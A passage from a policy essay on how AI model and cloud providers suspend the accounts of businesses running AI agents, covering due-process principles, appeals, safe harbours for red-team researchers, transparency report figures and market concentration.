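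A different coalition wrote the Santa Clara Principles for companies that moderate their users' posts. According to *The History of the Santa Clara Principles*, the first version, from May 2018, called for figures on enforcement, clear notice to users and a robust appeals process. Fourteen organisations published a longer version, *The Santa Clara Principles*, in 2021. It requires a company to tell users which material it acted against, which clause the material broke, how the company found it and whether a government was involved. Someone who took no part in the first decision must hear the appeal. Twelve large companies have endorsed the principles since 2018, but endorsement doesn't guarantee much. Google is one of them, and its automated checks still disabled an innocent developer's account in November 2026.

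Goodman thinks the Manila Principles suit infrastructure companies better, because the Santa Clara coalition wrote mainly for services that deal directly with users and said its text was not a template for regulation. He is probably right about timing. Someone who has lost one post may need only an appeal afterward, but a business that could lose its servers needs to be heard first if possible. The Santa Clara Principles are more useful on what a notice should contain and who should review a decision, so a provider could sensibly draw on both documents.

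Neither text fits agents perfectly. The Manila Principles would protect a company from liability for other people's material if the company wasn't involved in modifying it. That describes a cloud host but not a model provider, whose model writes the agent's messages. The principles also say that the law should not require a company to restrict material without a court order. A court would be far too slow to stop an agent that is emailing fake payment links, although this principle still lets a company act under its own rules.

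### Notice, reasons and a chance to answer

Notice of a suspension has to reach a person. The operator can't read a notice sent only to a mailbox in the suspended account, so the provider should also have a contact address outside it. The Santa Clara Principles call for notices in a durable form that a user can still read after losing the account. The provider should also notify the agent's software with an error code used only for suspensions. The program can then stop cleanly and pass its open tasks to a person, instead of retrying as it might after an ordinary network fault.

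The provider's reasons should be specific enough for the operator to find the problem. A link and an excerpt are enough for a social media post, but an agent's misconduct is often spread over many steps that each look harmless. Twelve £60 refunds are unremarkable on their own, but they suggest fraud if they all go to the same new bank card within ten minutes. The provider should therefore identify the whole series of requests, with times. It should also say whether a person or an automated check decided to cut off the agent. EU law already requires cloud hosts to give reasons of this kind in many cases.

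An operator usually has evidence that the provider lacks, such as order records, logs from its agent's tools or, in the lamp shop's case, the manufacturer's recall notice. A written reply with attachments is enough for most of these disputes, but the provider has to read it. The Santa Clara Principles require reviewers to consider new information that a user submits.

### Review and remedy

The Santa Clara Principles require review by a person or panel that had no role in the first decision and understands the language and context, so running the same automated check again is not enough. For agents, context would include the customer's line of business. For example, a reviewer who knows how security firms work is less likely to mistake security testers hired by a bank for thieves.

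Internal appeals can correct many errors. Goodman cites Meta's report that users successfully appealed about 198,000 of its hate speech decisions in the last quarter of 2022. But a company's own reviewers are not independent of it. Goodman suggests that infrastructure companies could set up an independent body like Facebook's Oversight Board, but expects them to resist paying for one that would limit their discretion.

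Restoring access is the minimum remedy. A wrongly suspended operator may also return to lower usage limits, cancelled overnight jobs and a fraud marker that makes another suspension more likely. The provider should undo all of these and correct anything it has told other companies. Neither set of principles asks for compensation, and most providers' contracts exclude lost profits. A fixed credit for each hour of wrongful suspension would at least give the provider a reason to review cases quickly.

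### Who should be heard

The operator should be heard first, since it holds the account and knows what it asked the agent to do. If the operator bought the agent from another company, the developer should also get a technical notice, without the operator's private data, because the fault may be in the product. Suspending each buyer would then punish them for a mistake that only the developer can fix.

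End users are usually too numerous to hear individually. The lamp shop's 6,000 customers mainly need to know that the agent has stopped and how to reach a person about a pending refund. The shop can tell them if the provider notifies it. End users' interests should still affect the decision, because stopping an agent that books patients' transport to hospital does more damage than stopping one that writes advertisements.

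People harmed by an agent need a way to complain and to learn what happened. The Santa Clara Principles would give people who report material a record of the outcome, and would let users appeal a decision to leave reported material up. Applied to agents, this would let someone who received the fake payment link challenge a provider's refusal to act.

Some complaints are made in bad faith. A rival lamp shop, for example, might report the agent for fraud in the week before Christmas. The Manila Principles ask complainants to give their reasons, identify the material, provide contact details and declare that they are acting in good faith, and say that abusive requests should be penalised. Those rules make sense for a competitor or a government department. A provider should be more lenient with an individual whose only evidence is a suspicious email, and should hide a complainant's name from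 an operator who might retaliate.

### How much procedure is enough?

A full hearing for every flagged agent would be slow and expensive. American courts face the same problem when a government agency wants to stop paying someone's benefits, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out the test they use. The decision binds governments and not private companies, but the test is a useful guide to what a provider should do.

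A state agency consulted George Eldridge's doctor and a psychiatrist and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It told him why, invited him to send more evidence and then ended his benefits. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court had required one for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), with an impartial decision-maker and the right to question witnesses.

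To decide how much procedure is due, the court weighs three factors:

- the private interest at stake, including how long a mistaken loss might last;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the court thought he was less likely than a welfare recipient to be left with nothing to live on. Doctors' reports were fairly reliable written evidence, which made an oral hearing less valuable. He could have a full hearing later, and would receive all the missed payments if he won. The court accepted this even though a final decision took more than a year.

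Two of these points carry over to agents. Most disputes about agents depend on logs, which a reviewer can read without questioning anyone in person. Like the welfare recipient, a firm that sells a single product built on agents may not survive a long wait. But Eldridge would have received back pay, while an operator with a standard contract will probably never recover its lost income. One of the court's main reasons for allowing a later hearing therefore doesn't apply, and a provider that won't compensate operators for its mistakes needs to correct them within hours or days.

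Before his payments stopped, Eldridge also received reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply, which is more than many suspended operators get.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm runs 40 agents through one account, and a model provider's check flags one of them for fraud. The provider thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is committing fraud, which would cost its victims $50,000 an hour. Each honest agent that sits idle costs the firm $4,000 an hour.

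Stopping the flagged agent prevents an expected harm of 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 an hour. It also wastes an expected 0.7 × $4,000 = $2,800 an hour, because there is a 70% chance that the agent is honest. The expected harm is much larger than the expected waste, so the provider is justified in stopping the agent at once.

Suspending the whole account prevents no additional harm, because nobody suspects the other 39 agents. Stopping them wastes 39 × $4,000 = $156,000 an hour, and adding the $2,800 brings the total to $158,800.

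The provider might do better still by blocking only the agent's access to payments. Suppose this would prevent 90% of the fraud and stop a quarter of the agent's useful work.

| Measure | Expected harm prevented per hour | Expected waste per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block payments for one agent | $13,500 | $700 | $12,800 |
| Stop one agent | $15,000 | $2,800 | $12,200 |
| Suspend the account | $15,000 | $158,800 | −$143,800 |

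If the possible fraud were costing $5,000 an hour instead of $50,000, the same method would give an expected harm of $1,500 an hour, less than the $2,800 lost by stopping the agent. The provider should then contact the firm and wait briefly for an answer before acting. At a 30% chance of fraud, the two costs are equal when the fraud costs about $9,300 an hour.

It also shows that suspending the account would be right if the provider suspects that someone has stolen a key all 40 agents share, because every agent could then be doing $50,000 of damage an hour. At the same 30% probability, the expected harm is $600,000 an hour and the expected waste is only $112,000.

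If fraud costs $50,000 an hour, stopping a single agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 7.4%. A provider using that threshold would stop many honest agents. Suppose one agent in a thousand is fraudulent, and an automated check flags 99% of the fraudulent agents and 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 99 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged agents would be fraudulent, but because that is above the threshold, the provider would still be justified in stopping each one.

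Ten out of every eleven suspended operators would then have done nothing wrong, so the speed of the review matters a great deal. In the original example, lengthening a suspension from four hours to four days raises the expected waste from $11,200 to $268,800, and the firm could pay for many reviewers with the difference.

A real provider will rarely know these figures, and it bears neither loss. It could ask operators in advance what an hour's outage would cost them and which agents must not stop without warning. Operators would have reason to exaggerate, but even a rough ranking would be better than treating every agent alike.

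### A ladder of measures

A provider can choose among measures of increasing severity and should start with the mildest one likely to work. In an emergency, that may be a severe one.

| Measure | When it fits | What the operator should get |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The harm is slow or reversible | The requests at issue and time to reply |
| Rate limit | A sudden burst of activity, perhaps a fault | The new limit and how to lift it |
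| Loss of certain tools | The harm comes through one channel, such as payments | A list of blocked tools and a quick review |
| Suspension of one agent | That agent may be doing fast or serious harm | Immediate reasons and a review within hours |
| Suspension of the account | The operator seems complicit, or its keys are stolen | The same, plus access to its data |
| Termination | A serious or repeated breach that a reviewer has confirmed | A hearing first, and time to move elsewhere |

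A rate limit helps when the harm grows with volume, as with spam, but does little against an agent that can leak a customer database in one request. Blocking a tool is more precise, but the provider may not control the tool. A model provider could refuse requests that offer the model a payment tool, while a payment firm could cancel the agent's key. A cloud host can suspend one agent without stopping the others only if the operator runs that agent on a separate machine. Operators who give each agent separate keys and machines therefore make it easier for suppliers to treat them fairly.

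Milder measures can also be unfair if the provider keeps them secret. If a provider slows an agent to a tenth of its usual speed without saying so, the operator may spend days looking for a bug. The Santa Clara Principles treat quiet measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, as enforcement that requires notice. Providers should likewise notify operators of rate limits and blocked tools.

### Emergency suspension and orderly shutdown

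An emergency suspension should require specific evidence that serious harm is likely to occur before the operator can reply. If no person confirms the suspension within, say, 24 hours, it should expire and the agent should regain access, perhaps without its riskiest tools. The Manila Principles require periodic review of any order that restricts material for a limited time. Without an expiry date, a precaution triggered by an automated check can become a penalty simply because nobody has reviewed it.

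If the danger allows, the provider should stop new tasks and let the agent finish those it has begun. If the lamp shop's agent has just refunded a customer £60, it needs a few more seconds to record the refund. If the provider has to stop the agent abruptly, it should give the shop a list of the agent's last requests so someone can check what was left unfinished. It should also remind the shop that the agent's other keys still work.

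A suspended operator should still be able to download its own data, even when its agent's misconduct justified the suspension. This data includes customer records and other stored files, past conversations, and the instructions the operator wrote for its agents. A host can provide access through a read-only login that cannot start a machine or send a message. The host can hold back stolen data and malware, and keep a copy of everything as evidence. The operator needs this access most after termination, when it has to rebuild elsewhere.

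### Does notice help attackers?

Providers object that notice warns wrongdoers. This objection is strong for warnings before a suspension, because a fraudster or hijacker can use the time to empty the account. Under the Manila Principles, a company may act first in exceptional circumstances. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies may make exceptions to notice, for example for spam, phishing and malware, but should set them out in their published rules.

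The objection is much weaker after the suspension. The agent has stopped, so a fraudster already knows that the provider has noticed something. Telling the operator which rule and which requests were involved reveals little more, because the fraudster knows what the agent sent. The detection method is still worth protecting, because a fraudster who learns that the provider flags more than ten refunds to one card can stop at ten.

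If even naming the requests would compromise an investigation, the provider can show the reviewer all the evidence and give the operator a summary, with a date by which it will disclose the rest or justify a further delay. An honest operator could still be unable to answer evidence it hasn't seen, so the reviewer would have to test that evidence more sceptically on the operator's behalf.

Fraudsters will also file appeals. They gain little if the agent stays suspended during the appeal, but many false appeals would delay honest operators. Providers could prioritize long-standing customers and cases where an hour's delay is expensive. New customers would then wait longer, which is a reason to hire enough reviewers.

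### Researchers whose accounts are suspended

People who test models for flaws often look like attackers, because they try to make a model do what its provider forbids. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. The artist got no warning or explanation, lost hundreds of dollars in fees and found it hard to open new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

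The study examined seven companies and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. It found evidence of an appeals process at only three. Longpre et al. also describe colleagues who avoided the most sensitive topics or delayed their work for fear of losing access. They acknowledge that they learned this from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research, so they may have missed people the rules deterred entirely.

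"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt the company.

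It is hard to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. One solution is for a university or nonprofit to vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own API key, and answer for any misuse. The company would not have to vet everyone itself, but it could exclude critics by choosing only friendly partners. The alternative is to let people appeal after a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers who apply published criteria. Protection would depend on what a person had done, so an attacker could not obtain it just by claiming good intentions.

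OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter version of the proposal, notes that another developer, Cohere, allowed stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

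The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models contains the strongest promise so far. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), bars signatories from "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Closing an evaluator's account would presumably count as technical retaliation.

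The evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally lets the company delay publication for no more than 30 business days. The promise appears in a section about evaluators the company selects under published criteria, so a researcher who just opens an ordinary account may not be covered.

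In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participating companies can display a banner on their profiles, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects its own testers, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before publishing.

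HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it and rules out legal action, but it doesn't explicitly require the adopting company to keep a researcher's account open. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose the lamp shop adopted it and invited a researcher to attack its refund agent with hidden instructions. The shop could promise not to sue, but the model provider could still suspend the account the agent runs on. The shop would need the provider's agreement before the test began.

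## What do providers disclose about the cut-offs they make?

A good appeals process lets a suspended customer get a mistake corrected, but outsiders need figures to tell whether a provider makes many mistakes. Stoughton and Rosenzweig found in 2022 that infrastructure companies disclosed almost none of their moderation decisions. Companies publish much more now, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly reports. But an operator can't use the worldwide figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare to work out how often any of them wrongly cuts off a business.

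### What each company publishes

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several grounds for bans, including repeated policy violations and signing up from an unsupported location, but the company doesn't break its figures down by ground or by type of customer. The total can also mislead because a spammer's throwaway account counts the same as the single account through which a software company serves two hundred shops.

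OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers government demands for data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but it has no figures for bans, appeals or reversals. An update in the same format would not show whether OpenAI wrongly closed accounts on November 7. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also publishes a yearly report under the Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report 2025* explains the standard tables that the subsidiary has to fill in.

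Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for July to December 2025 is more detailed. For each type of abuse, it gives the number of complaints about stored content that Cloudflare received and the number it acted on. For example, Cloudflare received 176 reports of threats and acted on seven. It acted on 177,864 reports of phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into giving up passwords, and on another 237,822 cases that it found itself. Cloudflare received only 840 appeals and counter-notices about phishing, and does not say how many succeeded.

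Cloudflare reports zero "Voluntary terminations" for a six-month period in which its software automatically ended the storage service of 59,843 accounts that it had linked to copyright complaints. Both figures are correct because Cloudflare reserves that heading for a "small number of well-publicized instances", such as Kiwi Farms. A reader who looked only at that heading would wrongly think Cloudflare had cut nobody off.

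The large cloud companies report mainly through the EU's template for the Digital Services Act. The *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) from Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, shows the template's ten parts, including government orders, complaints from outsiders, actions the company took on its own initiative, appeals and the use of automation. No part is set aside for business customers. The act also requires reversal figures only from online platforms, so an ordinary cloud host can report how many customers complained without reporting how many of those complaints led to a reversal.

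AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers all of 2025. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists 30 reports for that year, including one for Azure and two for versions of its Copilot assistant. Having a separate report for Azure is helpful because most Azure customers are businesses. Google's *Transparency Report* page listed 22 documents in early 2025, one of them for its hosting services. Google's twice-yearly *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, so it omits suspensions from Google Cloud or the Gemini API. Anthropic's EU report covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

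| Company | Accounts cut off | Grounds | Appeals | Reversals | Government demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Not broken down | 398,000 | 42,000 | For data only |
| OpenAI's main page, January–June 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | For data only: 794 |
| Cloudflare, July–December 2025 | About 60,000 | By type of abuse | 842 | No figure | To remove or block content: 19 |
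| AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds, EU reports | Part of wider counts | By category | Complaints received | Required only of platforms | Orders from EU countries |

Companies first had to publish reports using the common template in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The template alone will not make their figures comparable. Companies also send the Commission a separate statement for each restriction they impose, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counted these statements. Pinterest had filed about two for every monthly user in the EU, while X had filed one for roughly every 290. User behaviour is unlikely to explain a roughly 600-fold difference, so the companies are probably counting different things or automating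 different amounts of the work.

### How to read the reversal figures

Anthropic has published its figures for long enough to compare them over time. The older figures come from archived copies of the same page, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *Transparency Hub*. The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
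|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that people appealed, but 0.37% of all bans. Both rates are accurate, so a critic or the company could quote whichever one supports its case.

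The second number depends heavily on how many people appeal. Appeals amounted to 3.5% of bans and 10.6% of them succeeded, so Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans. If half as many people had appealed and the same share had won, it would have overturned 0.18% while making just as many mistakes. A provider could therefore lower this number by making its appeal form harder to find.

Neither percentage is the error rate, which also depends on the 11 million or so bans that nobody appealed:

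| Wrongful bans among those nobody appealed | Total wrongful bans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| One in a hundred | 152,000 | 1.3% |
| The same share as among appeals | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because someone who opened a thousand accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal every ban. The figure in the first row is almost certainly too low, because some innocent people miss the notice, give up or open another account. Anthropic's appeal form may also put some of them off, since they have to log in with the banned account to reach it.

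Even these estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. If its reviewers wrongly reject an appeal, the ban looks justified in the figures. Anthropic may also reverse a ban to give a second chance to someone who did break the rules. Outside review can also distort the figures. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that hears disputes between social media companies and their European users, decides for the user by default when a company doesn't send it the disputed content. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many of these default decisions, which reflect the companies' cooperation more than their accuracy.

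Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two reporting periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Its automated checks may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more generous. It may also have banned a different mix of people. Without a breakdown by reason for the ban, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

Comparisons with other industries don't help much either. Agence Europe reported in February 2026 that online platforms had overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions that Europeans contested over two years. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest share, but many of those decisions were about single posts. Removing a post is a different judgement from closing an account, and the people contesting each have different amounts to lose.

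Waiting times matter to a business as much as error rates. Cloudflare says it took a median of less than an hour to act on the reports it handled automatically and 154 hours to act on the rest, including the time it gives customers to respond to a notice. A suspended operator would also want to know how long an appeal takes, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't give that figure on their main pages.

*Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026), a forum post by a paying Google customer, describes a long wait for a decision on an appeal. Google acknowledged the appeal on June 2 and promised a decision within two business days, but more than three weeks later it still had not made one. The customer said the suspension had stopped the whole business. If Google published only the number of appeals it received and suspensions it reversed, this case would look like an unsuccessful appeal. The customer's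 software also received the error code that normally means a program has used up its quota, which would have made the suspension harder to recognise.

### Demands from governments

AI companies' figures on government demands mostly concern data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 demands for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, it received 309 demands in total and disclosed data in response to 209, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025.

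These reports help customers worried about surveillance, but they don't show how often officials asked the company to stop serving someone. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models does not appear in its enforcement figures for that half-year. Anthropic announced that order itself, but it might not announce a quieter request.

Cloudflare reports that in the second half of 2025 it received four government orders to remove stored content and 15 foreign orders to block websites whose traffic it carries. The blocking orders covered 2,791 web addresses. A US court also ordered it to end service to five accounts. When Cloudflare blocks a site in one country, it shows visitors a page that links to the order, so they can see who demanded the block and why.

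Cloudflare also publishes a list of things it has never done, such as giving a law enforcement agency a feed of its customers' traffic. In June, the list on its *Transparency Report* (2026) page had six items. None replaces the statement about political pressure that Cloudflare deleted after dropping 8chan.

### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly academic comparison of companies that develop large AI models, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to a model's effects after release. The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its practices, and collected public information about the six, including Anthropic, that did not. They then discussed the results with the companies.

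Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time. But the stricter indicators can't explain all of it, since Amazon lost two points while Mistral lost 37, and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before.

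The Index recorded progress on usage policies in 2024, when several companies explained how their policies work and how they enforce them. In 2025, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models scored slightly higher than the others, partly because they disclosed more about usage policies. An explanation of the enforcement process is useful to operators, but they can't tell from it how many customers have been wrongly cut off.

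A company's total score can't be used to answer that question either, because it combines enforcement with subjects such as energy use. The Index does suggest that Anthropic is generally more open than OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not. The difference between the two companies' ban figures fits that pattern.

### Why threat reports are no substitute

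Several providers also publish threat reports, which describe attackers they have caught and their methods. Anthropic says its reports help identify attack patterns and malicious actors. Cloudflare's *2026 Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) warns that criminals now often log in to systems instead of breaking into them. Security teams can use this information, which a table of bans would not include, to protect themselves.

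But a provider chooses which cases to describe in its threat reports, and it will naturally choose ones in which it is confident and the attacker is interesting. If a report described 50 banned accounts and the provider was right about all of them, those would be about one in every 228,000 accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. Readers could not use them to judge the other bans, because a provider would never pick a customer it had suspended by mistake as an example. Threat reports also leave out ordinary grounds for a cut-off, such as an unpaid bill or a change of owner.

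### What a useful report would contain

A provider that serves agents could publish the following every six months:

- The number of business and consumer accounts it served, and how many of each it warned, restricted, suspended or terminated. It should say whether a measure affected one agent or the whole account.
- The grounds, including those that involve no misconduct, such as unpaid bills, suspected hijacking and changes of ownership.
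- The number of cut-offs that an automated check decided without a person.
- Appeals received, decided, won and still open, with the median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth.
- The share of mistakes in a random sample of cut-offs, judged by people who took no part in the original decisions.
- Government demands to cut off a customer or withhold a model, including informal requests, and how many the provider accepted.

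The random sample is the most important addition, because it would include customers who never appealed. Suppose a model provider suspends 4,000 businesses in six months. Staff re-examine 400 of those suspensions, chosen at random, and find that 24 were wrong. That 6% error rate implies about 240 wrongful suspensions in total, though with sampling error the number is probably between 150 and 330. If the provider restored only 100 accounts on appeal, it must have left some innocent customers without service.

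An operator could use these figures to decide whether to rely on one provider. About one business in 2,000 was wrongly suspended in that half-year, and the operator could estimate from the waiting times how long such a suspension might last. A shop that can handle refunds by hand might accept the risk, while a travel company might pay for a second provider.

Network companies should report similar decisions. In October 2026, Cloudflare began continuously checking whether the bots it has verified respect websites' preferences, including limits on the number of requests. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) argues that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If an agent loses its verified status, many websites might turn it away at once. Cloudflare should publish how often it withdraws that status, and how often by mistake.

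### Security, privacy and cost

Broad totals give attackers little help, since a fraudster can't learn how to avoid a check from the number of people it caught. Anthropic already reports how it detected child sexual abuse material, attributing 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 to matches with known files and 2,018 to software that looks for new ones. Very narrow categories are riskier. If a provider reported that it had suspended two accounts for one particular kind of cyberattack, a gang that had lost two accounts might conclude that its others were safe. The provider could combine such categories or delay the figures.

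Some governments also forbid companies to disclose particular demands. A company's report could still give a total or a range where the law allows it, and state that some demands are missing. The legal demands section of Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* gives the share of demands that came with an order not to disclose them.

Privacy is a smaller problem for totals than for individual cases. The EU already collects individual cases on a large scale. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that online platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database in a standard format, without personal data. Business customers need a little more protection, because a detailed entry can identify a company without naming it. If only one hospital group used a provider's agents in a small country, an entry giving the country, the industry and the ground for the cut-off would identify it. The provider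 should merge any category with only a handful of customers. It could have its own staff or a confidential auditor examine the random sample, so that nobody else needs to read the conversations. If it has promised a customer not to keep logs, reviewers may lack the evidence to judge the case, so the report should count such cases separately.

Large providers have a weak case that these disclosures would be too much work. Microsoft prepared 30 EU reports for a single year, and Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. Re-examining a random sample of 2,000 bans would add about 0.5% to that caseload. If 2% of the sampled bans turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Counting the end users behind each suspended account would be harder, because the provider often doesn't know who they are, so that figure could remain optional.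 Even the basic report would be a burden for a host with a few employees, so a rule for agents could exempt small companies, as the Digital Services Act does.

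## How concentrated is control, and would a duty to serve help?

Three companies receive about three-fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and two companies receive most of what businesses pay for access to models. Their power over a customer depends on how easily that customer can switch to another supplier if one refuses service. Some scholars propose giving suppliers a duty to serve customers who can't switch, like the duty electricity companies have.

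### Who sells cloud computing and model access

The most widely quoted cloud figures come from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. Amazon has lost three percentage points in a year and Google has gained three, but the three leaders' combined share has hardly moved. It was 61%, 62% and 63% in the same quarter of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to earlier Synergy figures in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Between 2023 and 2026, the market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion.

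The best-known figures for model access come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. Its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of businesses' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to a Chinese newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

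A survey by the technology publication VentureBeat gives a very different ranking. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 33% of 162 companies named OpenAI's as their main platform for building agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's. Both surveys could be right, because VentureBeat counted each company once while Menlo counted dollars. A few firms that use coding agents heavily could raise Anthropic's share in Menlo's figures. A company can also build its agents with one firm's tools and pay another for the model.

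| Market | Who measured it | Shares | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide | Synergy Research Group | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 61% |
| Businesses' spending on model APIs | Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 95% |
| Main platform for building agents | VentureBeat | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 68% |

US antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, a total above 1,800 indicates a highly concentrated market. The total is about 1,360 for cloud computing, based on Synergy's market shares, and about 4,070 for APIs, based on Menlo's. Even if Menlo has overstated Anthropic's share by 15 points and those points belong to OpenAI, the API total would still be about 3,800.

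Spending can be a poor guide to dependence. Menlo found that open-weight models received only 4% of API spending but handled 19% of usage, so nearly a fifth of business usage already runs on models whose developers can't withdraw them. Price explains almost all of the gap between the two figures. Businesses pay an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of usage should account for about 4.2% of spending.

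### One company in several roles

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers, resells its models through Bedrock and competes with it by offering its own models. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon was also reportedly the partner that demonstrated the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards before the government's June 2026 order.

Nothing public suggests that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic. Amazon stood to lose money as an investor, and its customers lost Fable 5 when Anthropic switched the model off. A company that finds a dangerous flaw should report it. But Amazon knew Anthropic's technology well and had the government's trust, so its report could contribute to a worldwide cut-off without Amazon refusing service to anyone. An operator that used Fable 5 through Bedrock would have had no reason to suspect that Amazon, its reseller, was involved.

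Other suppliers of models and cloud computing also overlap. According to Asad Ramzanali's essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all significant investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud and sells Gemini. Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and SpaceX, with 3%, have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time.

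These ties make the market shares harder to interpret. A business that buys its servers from Microsoft and its model directly from Anthropic may depend on Microsoft for both, because Anthropic rents computers from Microsoft, as well as from Amazon and Google.

### How one refusal spreads

A company's refusal to provide service can affect people several contracts away. Suppose a lamp shop rents its agent from a software company, which buys access to Anthropic's Claude through a cloud provider. The software company, the cloud provider and Anthropic can each stop the agent, but the shop has a contract only with the software company.

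Accidental outages show that many people depend on cloud providers they didn't choose. When part of AWS failed in October 2025, WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit went down and some people couldn't get into their bank accounts, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports that a Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026 affected hospitals, schools and police. A deliberate cut-off usually affects a single account, but if that account belongs to a bank or a large software company, end users may be affected much as they are in an outage.

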